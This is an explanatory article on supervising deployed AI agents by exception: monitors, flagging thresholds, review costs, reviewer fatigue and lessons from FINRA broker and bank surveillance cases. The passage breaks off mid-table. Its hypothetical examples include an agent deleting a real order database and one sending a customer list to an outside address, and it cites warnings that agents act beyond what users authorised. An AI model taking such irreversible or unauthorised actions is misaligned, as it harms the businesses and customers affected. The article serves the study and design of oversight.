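# Human review of flagged actions by deployed AI agents

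## What does it mean to supervise agents by exception?

When AI agents are supervised by exception, software goes through their activity and flags the few actions that look wrong or risky, and people review only those. An agent is a program built around a language model that can run commands, change files and send messages, whereas a plain chatbot only writes text. Agents act far too often for people to check every step. A list of flagged cases is called an exception report, and brokers and banks already use such reports to supervise more business than anyone could read through in full.

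### What an agent's activity consists of

Researchers have not settled on one definition of an agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) offers a workable one, which is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. Much of the published evidence on agents comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the subject because it makes the Claude models and sells Claude Code, a programming agent.

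An agent works in a loop, which *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes for coding agents. The model reasons about the task and picks an action, a tool carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. The loop repeats until the task is complete.

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks an agent to find out why the refund test fails and fix it. The agent also has standing instructions from the company, such as to leave customer data alone. The model writes a line or two of reasoning and calls a tool that searches the code for the refund test. The agent then opens the refund code, runs the test, and corrects a line that rounds to the wrong cent. It runs all the shop's tests, and another one fails because an old test database interferes with it. The agent deletes the folder that holds the database, creates a new database, runs the tests again, and uploads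 the change to the team's shared code. It then sends the developer a short message.

An action is one step by which an agent affects something, such as a command, a file edit or a message. The refund task took nine, counting the commands that only read, which is close to the average of 7.6 tool calls per request that Liu and colleagues found. Most of the nine could do little damage. But the deletion, though harmless if the folder holds made-up orders, is disastrous if a setting has pointed the command at real ones, and the command looks the same in both cases.

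To tell the two apart, a reviewer needs the trajectory, the full ordered record of what the agent saw, wrote and did in the task. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent keeps such a record, storing its thoughts, its actions and their results for each session, according to *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026). Most coding agents leave no public record of this kind, which is one reason outsiders know less about how agents behave than the companies that run them do.

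### More than anyone can read

The refund task would take a few minutes to read through, but there are too many such tasks for people to read them all. Liu and colleagues studied a sample of GitHub Copilot activity from the first week of June 2026 that contained 13.5 million sessions and 774.7 million tool calls. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each call would check 14,400 in a forty-hour week, so checking that sample in a week would take about 54,000 reviewers.

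Monitoring only users' requests would not help much, because users' messages triggered just 13% of the calls to the language model. The agent's own loop triggered the other 87% as it worked through a request. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern outside programming, with the loop accounting for 89% of calls in a Microsoft 365 research agent.

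How long an agent runs without human intervention varies widely. Anthropic measured Claude Code's turns, each of which lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic calls turn length an imperfect measure of autonomy, because a more capable model finishes sooner and several agents working in parallel get more done in the same time. Outside researchers found a similar pattern in *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of coding sessions that developers chose to make public, where the median Claude Code turn lasted about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes.

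Short turns are a poor measure of a person's total load, because one person can run many agents at once. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that on June 11, 2026, the median OpenAI employee had turns running for 2.5 hours in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Employees at the 99th percentile generated about 71 hours of agent work in an average day, which requires several agents working around the clock. Outside OpenAI, though, about two thirds of users never ran two agents at the same time in the week studied.

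According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, OpenAI found in an internal assessment that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human intervention in October 2026, up from 23% in March.

Oversight also seems to decrease as tasks get harder. In Anthropic's data from outside customers, humans were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Claude classified the calls and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the figures as upper bounds.

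An agent that stopped to ask whenever something was amiss would itself select many of the actions that people need to review. Evidence conflicts on whether agents ask more often than users interrupt them. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more often than users interrupt it. In *SWE-chat*, the agent asked in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%. The two studies drew on different users, which may account for some of the gap. Even an agent that asked often would miss some problems, because it asks only when it registers some uncertainty, so an agent that mistook the shop's real orders for test data would delete them without asking.

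### The exception principle

Factory managers faced the same problem with paperwork, and the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor named the remedy in *Shop Management* (1903). Taylor described a manager at a large firm who sits "fairly swamped at his desk" by incoming paper and thinks he should initial every sheet. Under the "exception principle", the manager instead gets condensed reports in which an assistant has already pointed out any departures from past averages or from the standard. He can absorb these in a few minutes and spend the rest of the day on wider policy and on studying the people under him. Taylor wanted the reports to cover every element of the management and to include the especially good exceptions as well as the especially bad. A queue that holds only suspected harm meets neither requirement, and its reviewers learn nothing from it about the activity that wasn't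 flagged.

### The stages from activity to decision

In Taylor's office, the assistant did the selecting. With agents, a monitor does most of it. A monitor is software, often itself a language model, that reads an agent's activity and scores or flags it. A flag marks a case for blocking, further checking or human review. The monitor is only one part of the arrangement, which has eight stages between an agent's action and a person's decision about it.

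1. The organisation settles which activity is in scope. It might include the agents on its own servers and leave out those on employees' laptops.
2. Within that scope it may examine only a sample, since monitoring costs money.
3. The monitor scores each case in the sample. The score can come from a fixed rule, such as one that picks out every command that deletes files, or from a language model that rates how suspicious a trajectory looks.
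4. A threshold turns scores into flags. It is the value at which the software flags a case: with a threshold of 70 out of 100, a deletion that scores 65 passes unmarked.
5. Later filters discard some of the flags, for instance duplicates, or cases that a second model with more context judges to be false alarms.
6. The remaining cases reach a queue, in some order. If the queue is longer than the reviewers' working day, the cases at the bottom wait or lapse.
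7. A reviewer records a disposition, which is the decision on the case: to dismiss it, to correct something, or to escalate it to someone with more authority.
8. Something follows, or fails to. The shop restores its orders from a backup, takes the agent's access to the database away, or changes the rule that let the command through.

The deletion in the refund task can drop out at any of the first six stages, and the reviewer sees no sign of it in any of these cases. The agent may run on a laptop outside the scope, the sample may skip the trajectory, or the score may fall just under the threshold. These losses need different remedies, because a better monitor cannot catch activity it never receives, and adding reviewers does not recover cases that a filter has already removed.

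Cost affects most of these choices. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* notes that agents are expensive to run and that monitoring them can add comparable costs. It also says that a poorly calibrated system either overwhelms the people who watch it or misses critical failures. Moving a threshold reduces one of these problems but worsens the other.

### Checking before an action and reviewing after it

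A pre-action check, made by software or by a person answering a permission prompt, can stop an action before it runs. If something had held up the deletion until somebody looked at the folder, the shop's orders would have been safe. A later review could not have prevented the deletion. However, the agent has to wait for a pre-action check, and the checker knows the trajectory only up to that point. Many users prefer to skip the check. Anthropic found that people who had used Claude Code for about 750 sessions let it approve all its own actions in over 40% of sessions.

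Offline monitoring means flagging and reviewing an agent's records after it has acted. This is too late to prevent the action, but the reviewer can see the whole trajectory, including the results. Some harm is visible only across many steps. For example, an agent might open a list of customers and, twenty steps later, send a message to an outside address. Each action looks unremarkable alone, and only someone who reads them together will notice that the message contains the list. The review can also lead to repairs and to changes in what the agent may do, which can prevent the next case.

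A monitor can also follow an agent while it works and halt it partway. This prevents the remaining steps but does not undo the completed ones. In the customer list example, halting the agent helps only if it happens before the message goes out.

How much an organisation loses by reviewing late depends on how many actions cannot be undone. Partnership on AI gives payments, deleted data and sent communications as examples, and argues that such actions, along with high stakes and wide access to tools, call for real-time detection. Irreversible actions seem to be rare. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls from its customers' software, Anthropic classed 0.8%, or about 8,000, as irreversible. This figure is uncertain because Claude classified each tool call without seeing the rest of the task, and some of the actions may have taken place in simulations. It suggests that review afterwards can correct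 most mistakes, but that a small share of actions need a check beforehand.

### Four measures of a flagging system

A flagging system can fail by missing a harmful action, by flagging a harmless one, or by not checking an action at all, whether it works before or after the action. The invented figures below group 1,000 actions by how the monitor handled them and whether they were harmful.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
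|---|---|---|---|
| Examined and flagged | 15 | 39 | 54 |
| Examined, not flagged | 5 | 741 | 746 |
| Not examined | 10 | 190 | 200 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

Coverage is the share of activity that the monitor examines at all: 800 of 1,000 actions, or 80%.

The false-negative rate is the share of harmful actions examined by the monitor that it fails to flag. The monitor examined 20 harmful actions and missed 5, so its false-negative rate was 25%.

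The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases examined that it flags anyway, here 39 of 780, or 5%.

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are in fact harmful, 15 of 54, or about 28%.

People easily confuse the false-positive rate with precision because both concern false alarms. The monitor in the table flags only one in twenty harmless actions, but 72% of the actions reviewers open are harmless because harmless actions far outnumber harmful ones. Harmful actions are much rarer in practice than the table's 30 in 1,000, which lowers precision further.

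The false-negative rate can also mislead, because it counts only the actions the monitor examined. In the table, the monitor examined 20 of the 30 harmful actions and flagged 15 of them. A company could truthfully report that its monitor catches three quarters of harmful actions, even though only half of the 30 were flagged. If a later filter then wrongly discards 3 of the flagged actions, reviewers see 12 of the 30.

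An organisation can estimate the precision of its flagging from the decisions that reviewers routinely record. To estimate the false-negative rate, someone has to review unflagged cases.

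## How do brokers and banks use exception reports?

Brokerage firms use exception reports partly to catch representatives who trade too much in a customer's account. A representative who earns a commission on every trade profits even when the customer loses. Each trade can look reasonable on its own, so the excess becomes visible only over weeks or months. Software adds up the trades in each account and lists the accounts that exceed a limit, which a supervisor then reviews. Banks search for money laundering in much the same way.

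FINRA, a not-for-profit organisation, regulates American brokerage firms that deal with the public. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, oversees it. FINRA's settlements with firms describe in detail how exception reports go wrong. The firms discussed below settled without admitting or denying the findings. Settlements cover failures, so they don't show how often the reports work.

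### From trades to a decision

The process starts with a record of each trade's account, security, number of shares, price, commission and time. Many smaller brokers send their trades to a clearing firm, which settles them and keeps the accounts. The clearing firm's software can produce the exception reports.

For each account, the software computes two ratios based on equity, which is the account's value minus any borrowed money. The turnover rate is the value of the account's purchases divided by its equity. The cost-to-equity ratio is the commissions and other trading costs the customer paid, divided by the account's equity. It shows the gain the account needs to cover those costs.

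- Annualised turnover = (total purchases ÷ average equity) × (12 ÷ number of months)
- Annualised cost-to-equity = (total costs ÷ average equity) × (12 ÷ number of months)

In an invented example, an account holds $20,000 at the end of January, $19,000 at the end of February and, after the customer pays in more money, $36,000 at the end of March. Its average equity is $25,000. During the quarter, the representative buys $50,000 worth of shares and the customer pays $1,500 in costs. The purchases are twice the average equity, which is an annualised turnover of 8. The costs are 6% of average equity, or 24% a year, so the investments would have to gain 24% a year for the customer to break even.

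FINRA regards annualised turnover above six as suspect, according to Financial Planning's *Less-common commissions still a temptation for excessive trading, FINRA case shows*, and it has treated a cost-to-equity ratio above 20% as a red flag. The invented account exceeds both figures, so it goes on the list. An account can also exceed one figure but not the other. If the same trades had cost the customer $300, turnover would still be 8 but the cost-to-equity ratio would be under 5%, and the supervisor would have much less to worry about.

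The list goes to a principal, the industry's name for a registered supervisor. The principal has to find out what can't be determined from the ratios, such as whether the representative recommended the trades or the customer ordered them, and whether the customer wanted to take such risks. The principal then records a disposition, such as dismissing the case with a reason, restricting the account, or escalating the case to the compliance department.

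Reviewers need to check a representative's explanation against other evidence. InvestmentNews' *FINRA complaint slams California firm for 'ruinous' trading in senior client's account* describes a case in which FINRA alleges that someone at the firm relied on a representative's claim to be copying the trades of an outside manager who traded little. The representative allegedly traded far more often than that manager did, and bought back into companies the manager had already sold out of. FINRA also alleges that the firm's procedures required no reviews based on turnover or cost-to-equity, which would have provided a check on the representative's claim.

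### The report that Joseph Stone Capital left unread

The clearing firm for Joseph Stone Capital, a brokerage firm, supplied it with an "active account report" that flagged accounts with high commissions relative to equity. FINRA found that the principal responsible for actively traded accounts often did not review the report. Between January 2015 and June 2020, Joseph Stone failed to identify or address excessive trading in 25 accounts, whose owners paid about $1 million in commissions and other trading costs. The cost-to-equity ratios in these accounts ranged from 21% to 96%.

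BrokeAndBroker's *Stone Cold Day of Reckoning for FINRA and Self Regulation* (2022), a blog post highly critical of FINRA, quotes the settlement letter at length. Until November 2017, the firm did not require the principal to look at the active account reports regularly. Instead, he made his own calculations by hand, dividing commissions by the account's current value rather than its average equity. This often made the costs look lower than they were. In the invented account above, he would divide $1,500 by the $36,000 in the account at the end of March. The result, about 17% a year, is below the 20% mark only because the customer had just paid in more money.

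The delay was costly for one customer, whom the letter calls Customer B. The report dated April 30, 2016 showed that the customer had paid more than $4,000 in commissions in the three months since opening the account, for a cost-to-equity ratio of more than 21%. (The ratio seems to cover only those three months, which would mean an average balance of about $19,000 and a yearly rate of around 84%.) The principal did not review that report or look at the account's trading until December. By then Customer B had paid over $19,000, most of which a review in May could have prevented.

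When the firm did respond, its remedy was weak. In several cases, including Customer B's, it restricted the commission the representative could charge. But FINRA found that in several instances the firm limited neither the number of trades nor the total commissions, so representatives had an incentive to earn the money back by trading more often, the behaviour that had caused the problem.

FINRA ordered the firm to pay customers about $825,000. It suspended three supervisors for two to five months and eight representatives for three to eight months. The principal who had not read the reports received a five-month suspension and a $5,000 fine.

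BrokeAndBroker also blames FINRA. FINRA says it examines every firm at least once every four years, and the failures went on for five and a half years, so an examiner should have had a chance to spot them. The post proposes that FINRA require a standard set of exception reports and receive a copy of each one when the firm does. A second reader would help where a single principal leaves reports unopened. However, FINRA had about 3,400 member firms and 3,600 employees at the time, so the firms' reports would create another very long queue, with reviewers who know less about the customers.

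### How banks look for money laundering

A bank's monitoring software runs scenario rules, each describing a pattern that money launderers are known to use. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, for example, so criminals may split a large sum into smaller deposits. A simple rule might flag any account that receives three cash deposits of $8,000 to $10,000 within a week. Other rules might flag money that arrives and leaves within a day or two, or payments that do not fit the customer's stated business.

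Each match produces an alert. An analyst compares the activity with what the bank knows about the customer, since three large cash deposits in a week may be normal for a busy restaurant but odd for a student. The analyst then closes the alert or opens an investigation, which reviews the account's history and any linked accounts. If the activity still looks suspicious, the bank files a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, part of the US Treasury. Because this report doesn't establish that anyone committed a crime, the bank's own records give only a rough idea of what share of its alerts involved actual crimes.

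Brokers have similar duties under FINRA's Rule 3310. FINRA (2024) describes how American Portfolios Financial Services relied entirely on an exception report from its clearing firm that listed deposits of low-priced shares. The report gave basic facts about the deposits but no history or totals, so a reviewer who read every line would have seen only a series of deposits. The report could not show that several customers were repeatedly depositing such shares, selling some or all of them, and withdrawing the money soon afterwards, often while the price was spiking or someone was promoting the stock. FINRA fined the firm $225,000.

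Reviewers also need enough time. TradeStation Securities paid $700,000 to settle findings about its anti-money-laundering programme. According to FX News Group's *FINRA imposes $700k fine on TradeStation Securities*, its software produced about 100 alerts per trading day between 2016 and 2019, and they were reviewed mainly by two or three analysts who also had other duties. Even with no other work, the analysts would have had about 10 to 14 minutes per alert in an eight-hour day.

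### What firms have to do

FINRA's Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a supervisory system "reasonably designed" to achieve compliance with the law and with FINRA's rules, and to put its procedures in writing. A firm must also investigate red flags and act when it finds misconduct. The rule does not require a particular report or threshold, and a firm can miss some misconduct without violating the rule.

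FINRA's guidance is more specific about fitting the system to the business. Its *Manipulative Trading* recommends setting surveillance parameters and thresholds separately for different classes of product, such as listed shares, options and bonds. Its *2026 annual regulatory oversight report* (2025) lists common failings in anti-money-laundering programmes, including monitoring tools that do not suit the firm's business and too few staff, particularly after the firm has grown. Some firms also have no procedure for other departments to pass on what they notice, so a cybersecurity team might find a hijacked account and never tell the people who file suspicious activity reports.

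The report also advises firms to check periodically that their alerts and exception reports are working. An empty exception report can mean either that nothing went wrong or that the report is broken. FINRA found that a technical fault at Cantor Fitzgerald caused an exception report to produce no data for 75 trading days. That exception report covered share orders for which a better price might have been available, and the firm missed some of those prices as a result.

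New York goes further with a regulation called Part 504, which since January 2017 has applied to banks and some other firms that the state's Department of Financial Services supervises. They must base their monitoring on an assessment of their own risks and document their scenarios, thresholds and underlying assumptions. They must test the whole system before and after it goes into use, and keep reviewing whether the scenarios and thresholds still make sense. The tests must cover the data fed into the system, which matters because some activity at TD Bank and JPMorgan never entered surveillance. Firms must also set out how staff investigate alerts, who decides what to do about them and how they record the decision. Every year, the board or a senior officer must confirm in writing that the firm complies.

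### Alerts that nobody opened at Merrill Lynch

In August 2024 BofA Securities and Merrill Lynch, both part of Bank of America, agreed to pay $3 million over their surveillance for manipulative trading. Some of that surveillance was meant to detect wash trading, in which someone buys and sells the same security to create a false impression of activity. FINRA found that the firms had failed to review the alerts from three of their surveillance patterns. The unreviewed alerts were about 155 on shares, covering some 700 trades, and about 1,000 on options, covering some 125,000 trades, according to InvestmentNews' *Bank of America, Merrill Lynch fined $3M over "deficient" supervision systems* (2024). The firms discovered the failure only in August 2020, while answering a regulator's questions, although their internal tests should have alerted them earlier. Merrill said that no clients were harmed.

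Workload can hardly explain this. Glen Barrentine, in *Firms Fined for Failing to Monitor Manipulative Trading*, puts the gap at almost four years, so alerts averaged little more than one per trading day. He suggests that the firms needed a process to ensure that somebody was reviewing alerts on time. Even a weekly count of alerts produced and closed, sent to someone other than the reviewers, would have shown the problem within a month.

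The settlement also covered alerts that the software never produced because its settings were too narrow. Barrentine gives the example of a rule that matched two trades only if they had the same volume and price and took place within about ten seconds of each other. Anyone who waited a minute between the trades would have escaped it. The vendor offered other modules, and InvestmentNews reports that the firm could not explain why it had chosen the ones it used. Barrentine accepts that wider settings can flood reviewers with false alarms, and advises firms to try several settings, record how many alerts each produces, and write down the reasons for their choice.

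Velocity Clearing, another brokerage firm, had the opposite problem. It installed a new surveillance system in July 2023 that generated about 15.2 million alerts, according to FX News Group's *Velocity Clearing to pay $1M fine for alleged non-compliance with rules*. The firm closed nearly all of them without investigation, and in early 2025 more than 5.2 million were still waiting for review. Velocity settled on September 30, 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *Automated System Monitoring Failures Lead to $1 Million FINRA Fine*. By then the system had produced at least 25,000 alerts per trading day, more than any compliance department of ordinary size could read.

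Velocity's records also show how a false-alarm rate can mislead. Counting closed alerts as false alarms would suggest that almost every alert was false, when nobody had checked. Dispositions give a usable estimate of precision only if reviewers examined the cases.

### What regulators have said about AI agents

FINRA's 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025 and still the latest edition in early December 2026, covers AI agents. Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes agents as a new focus. The relevant chapter, FINRA's *GenAI*, warns that agents may act without human approval or go beyond what the user intended or authorised. It adds that tasks with many steps can make outcomes hard to trace or explain, which is a problem for anyone reviewing them later.

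The chapter suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems and data, where to put a human in the loop, how to track the agent's actions and decisions, and how to limit what it can do. For generative AI in general, it mentions keeping logs of prompts and outputs, recording which version of a model was in use, and having people check outputs regularly for errors. All of this is advice about what firms "may wish to consider", and FINRA gives no thresholds, sampling rates or equivalent of the turnover ratio.

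FINRA followed up on January 27, 2026 with a post on how its members use agents (Orrick, *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services*, 2026). In the post, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Greg Ruppert notes that agents may lack the transparency and predictability that traditional supervision assumes. He lists six types of agent that firms are beginning to explore, including one that monitors trading activity or alerts for signs of market manipulation. An agent may therefore now do part of the reviewing at issue in the Merrill and Velocity cases, and the firm would then have to supervise the agent as well as the trades. Ruppert says that the post creates no new requirements and that existing rules, which FINRA intends to be technology-neutral, continue to apply.

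The SEC has since taken a similar approach in its examination priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, released on October 23, 2026. National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities* reports that examiners will assess whether firms' use of AI is consistent with their existing duties, including supervision. They will also review how firms supervise the AI they use to detect fraud.

### What carries over to agents

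The organisational lessons apply to agents with little change. Someone has to be responsible for reading the flags, and someone else has to check that this happens. A company that runs agents should also be able to explain its monitor's settings and should notice if the monitor stops raising flags. The response to a flag has to deal with the cause. Blocking an agent's delete command doesn't do this if the agent can still destroy the same file by overwriting it, much as capping commissions didn't at Joseph Stone.

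The measurements are harder to transfer to agents. Each trade is a separate record with standard fields, so anyone with the records and the formula will get the same turnover rate. Some agent actions can be measured this way too. A company can count an agent's payments or its messages to outside addresses, and list the agents with unusually high totals. But the deletion in the online shop's refund task would not stand out in such a list, because many harmless agents delete a folder every day and no field in the log records whether this one held real orders. Deletions also have no obvious equivalent of average equity to divide by, since the normal number depends on the task.

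Another difference is that an agent can delete a whole database in one step, while excessive trading does its damage gradually. Even a monthly report could therefore have saved Customer B about $15,000 of the $19,000.

A brokerage supervisor can check a representative's explanation against the clearing firm's records, which are independent of it. A reviewer can likewise check an agent's stated reasons against a log of its tool calls, if the agent cannot alter the log. But the agent produced those reasons itself, so a reviewer who relies on them is in the same position as the firm that allegedly believed its representative was copying a cautious manager.

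## How is a flagging threshold set?

An organisation can set a threshold by working out which cases are worth a reviewer's time. It can also start from how many cases its reviewers can handle in the hours they have. Either way, the result depends heavily on how rare harm is.

### Rare harm and false alarms

Suppose a company's agents take one million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor has a false-positive rate of 0.4% and a false-negative rate of 17%, the figures that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives for the software that checks Claude Code's actions. The monitor flags 83 of the harmful actions and 0.4% of the 999,900 harmless ones, or about 4,000. Reviewers receive about 4,080 flags a day, and only 2% of them are for harmful actions. At five minutes each, the flags take 340 hours to review, a full day's work for more than 40 people.

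Even catching every harmful action would raise precision only to 2.4%, because the 4,000 false alarms would remain. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.04% instead would leave about 480 flags, of which 17% would be real, and reviewers could read them in 40 hours.

Axelsson made the same point about computer break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), using the example of a small installation that logs a million records a day and suffers two attempted intrusions. Even if the detector caught both, with 100 false alarms a day only about 2% of alarms would be real. Axelsson expected a security officer to start ignoring alarms well before that point, based on studies of operators in power stations and factories, because nobody had run such experiments in computer security. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations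 Centers* (2026), a survey, cites a large security operation in which only about one alert in 10,000 was linked to a real attack.

A company therefore can't judge from error rates alone whether it can use a monitor. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, advises teams to convert the rates into an expected number of cases for people to review. A 1% false-positive rate, for example, produces 10,000 false alarms per million harmless actions. Some hospitals already choose thresholds this way. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes a programme that shows clinicians how many alerts they would get at several thresholds, along with the precision and the share of real cases caught. Some of those thresholds give two or three alerts per real case, compared with 49 for the company in the example.

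### What a review is worth

Reviews are worthwhile even when few flagged cases are harmful, if the harm is expensive enough. A review is worth its cost when prH > c, where p is the probability that the case is harmful, r is the chance that a review prevents the harm, H is the cost of the harm, and c is the cost of the review.

- Expected cost without a review: p × H
- Expected cost with a review: c + p × (1 − r) × H

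The review is worth doing when the second figure is smaller than the first, which happens when p × r × H is greater than c. The monitor should therefore flag a case when:

**p > c / (H × r)**

Suppose a five-minute review costs $5, losing the online shop's orders would cost $50,000, and a review has a 50% chance of preventing the loss. The threshold is then 5 / (50,000 × 0.5) = 0.0002, or one chance in 5,000. The 4,080 flags are well above this threshold on average, since one in 49 flagged actions is harmful. Reviewing them all would cost about $20,000 a day and prevent about $2 million of harm, if every harmful action cost as much as the lost orders.

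The formula requires a true probability, and a monitor's score usually isn't one. If a language model scores a deletion 70 out of 100, that doesn't mean 70% of such deletions do harm. A company can estimate the probability by grouping past cases by score and counting the harmful ones in each group, but because harm is so rare, it needs many reviewed cases, including low-scoring ones. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give an example from medicine in which a cancer test's predictions are all divided by ten. The test would still rank patients correctly by risk, but a man with a 40% risk would be told it was 4% and might turn down a biopsy he needed.

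The value of r is also uncertain. It depends on both whether the reviewer recognises the harm and whether there is still time to prevent it, so it is close to zero for an irreversible payment that has already gone out. An even chance may be too high for a person answering permission prompts. In a test described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. If r were 13.6%, the threshold would rise to about 0.0007.

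The value of r also varies with the kind of action. In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of reviews by experiment. Each time an agent proposed a tool call, they randomly chose whether a reviewer checked it or it ran directly, then compared how the tasks turned out. In simulated customer service for a retailer, reviews helped with several kinds of order-handling call. In a second set of tasks, the effect varied with the agent and the ability tested, and a review could make the outcome worse. The reviewer was a model and the outcome measured was usually task success, so these results don't give a value of r for people preventing harm. A company could use the same design to find one, but it would have to let some suspicious actions run unreviewed.

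Mistakes can also build on each other, which the formula leaves out. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models an agent whose unreviewed errors feed into its later actions, so the expected harm per action grows as people review fewer actions. If that harm starts at about a third of the cost of a review and errors grow as the model assumes, total cost is lowest when people review about a fifth of actions.

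### More cases than hours

In the example, the average action has a one in 10,000 chance of being harmful. The threshold is one in 5,000, so an action needs to be only twice as risky as the average to qualify for review. If a tenth of the million actions qualified, reviewing them would take more than 8,000 hours a day, or over 1,000 full-time reviewers. Each review would be worth its $5 in expectation, but few companies could find and train that many people.

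According to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), the number of cases multiplied by the time each one needs must not exceed the reviewers' available time. Ten reviewers with six hours a day for flags have 60 hours, enough for 720 five-minute reviews. To review all 4,080 flags, they could spend only 53 seconds on each. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence that when a promotion left patent examiners with fewer hours per application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. Rushing flag reviews would probably lower r in the same way.

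When reviewers' hours are fixed, the company should instead rank cases by the harm a review is expected to prevent per minute, and have reviewers work down the list until time runs out. The three invented cases below all have an r of 0.5.

| Case | Probability of harm | Cost of harm | Minutes to review | Expected harm prevented | Per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion of a scratch folder | 20% | $500 | 5 | $50 | $10 |
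| Large code change that may expose customer data | 2% | $50,000 | 20 | $500 | $25 |
| Payment to a new supplier, held until approved | 1% | $50,000 | 5 | $250 | $50 |

Ranking by probability would put the scratch folder first and the payment last. Ranking by harm prevented per minute reverses the order.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, tested a similar ranking on 720 answers to questions about financial reports and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong. The review limit was 144 answers. Ranking by estimated risk of error alone selected almost only wrong answers, but just 43 or so had errors that could be corrected from the available evidence. Ranking by risk, ease of correction and impact together selected about 102 such answers.

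The test involved no human reviewers, and the researchers assumed the values for ease of correction and impact. The second ranking left more serious error in place overall. It also left every answer that overstated a finding's scope unreviewed, because such answers were hard to correct. A company that ranks agents' actions this way could likewise neglect a whole kind of harm because each case takes a long time to investigate.

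With a fixed budget, the effective threshold is wherever the reviewers stop. Suppose the last case they reach takes five minutes to review and has a 1% chance of causing $50,000 of harm. Reviewing it costs $5 and prevents $250 of expected harm. The next case on the list is probably worth almost as much, so the company should hire more reviewers. Singh, Shah and Vickers, in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, give a method for calculating how much of a medical model's benefit survives when staff can act on only some of its alerts.

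A fixed budget also means that the threshold moves with the workload, so a deletion that somebody would read on a quiet day may go unread on a busy one. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, derive a threshold of the same form as the one above for people checking AI drafts, except that theirs also accounts for the delay each review causes to everything else in the queue. As the queue grows, a review causes more delay and the threshold rises. In one of their worked cases, the threshold rises from an 11% chance of error to 33% as riskier drafts become more common. Reviewers who try to use their time well therefore skip more drafts just when more of them are wrong, though this result comes from mathematics rather than from observing real reviewers.

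The company can also reduce the number of cases. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer. When the queue exceeds that limit, the company slows or pauses the agents or brings in more reviewers.

### Two-stage flagging

Another way to shorten the queue is to check the flags again before a person sees them. A fast filter that uses little compute examines every action and flags anything remotely suspicious. A slower, more thorough check then examines only those flags and discards the ones it classifies as harmless.

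Anthropic's figures come from a system of this kind, although a flag there blocks the action instead of sending it to a reviewer. Its fast filter alone has a false-positive rate of 8.5% and a false-negative rate of 6.6%. In the example of a million actions, the filter would flag about 85,000 harmless actions and 93 harmful ones, which would take people about 7,000 hours to review. The second check discards about 95% of the false alarms, but also about ten of the 93 flags on harmful actions. This leaves the 4,080 flags described earlier and raises precision from 0.1% to 2%.

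The fast filter has to flag liberally because the second check never sees what the filter lets through, so it can't catch the seven harmful actions the filter misses. The second check can be slow because it handles less than a tenth of the actions. A company that buys the two stages separately should test them together, because if both tend to miss the same kind of harm, multiplying their separate error rates will give a misleading result.

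Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the cost of the harm. If each harm costs $50,000, cases are worth reading only when at least one in 5,000 is harmful. The second check discards about 81,000 cases, of which roughly one in 7,800 is harmful, so they are not worth reading. If each harm cost $100,000, the threshold would be one in 10,000 and the discarded cases would be worth reading. Averaging over everything the fast filter flags would hide this, because about one in 900 of those cases is harmful, which makes all of them seem worth reading.

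The figure of ten lost cases is uncertain because Anthropic measured the miss rates on only 52 real actions, and the two rates differ by about five of those actions.

### Reviewers who tire

The formula treats r as constant, but a person's judgment may get worse with every case. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) explored how this would affect a threshold. Turan labelled 125 actions by a coding agent as safe, needing approval, or to be blocked. Many were hard to judge, such as installing a software package, and some were disguised attacks. A language model scored the risk of the actions that fixed rules could not settle.

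Turan also had a language model label the actions in the roles of a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one who was strict about compliance. Agreement among the three was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. If people disagree as much as these simulated reviewers did, a monitor's precision depends partly on who judges the flags.

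The study then simulated a reviewer who gets tired. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews reaches a set capacity. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each further review, until it reaches 20%. Raising or lowering the threshold changes how many actions go to the reviewer.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to send for review | Danger that gets through at the best share | Danger that gets through if everything goes to review |
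|---|---|---|---|
| 10 actions | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 actions | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 actions | 72% | 22% | 39% |

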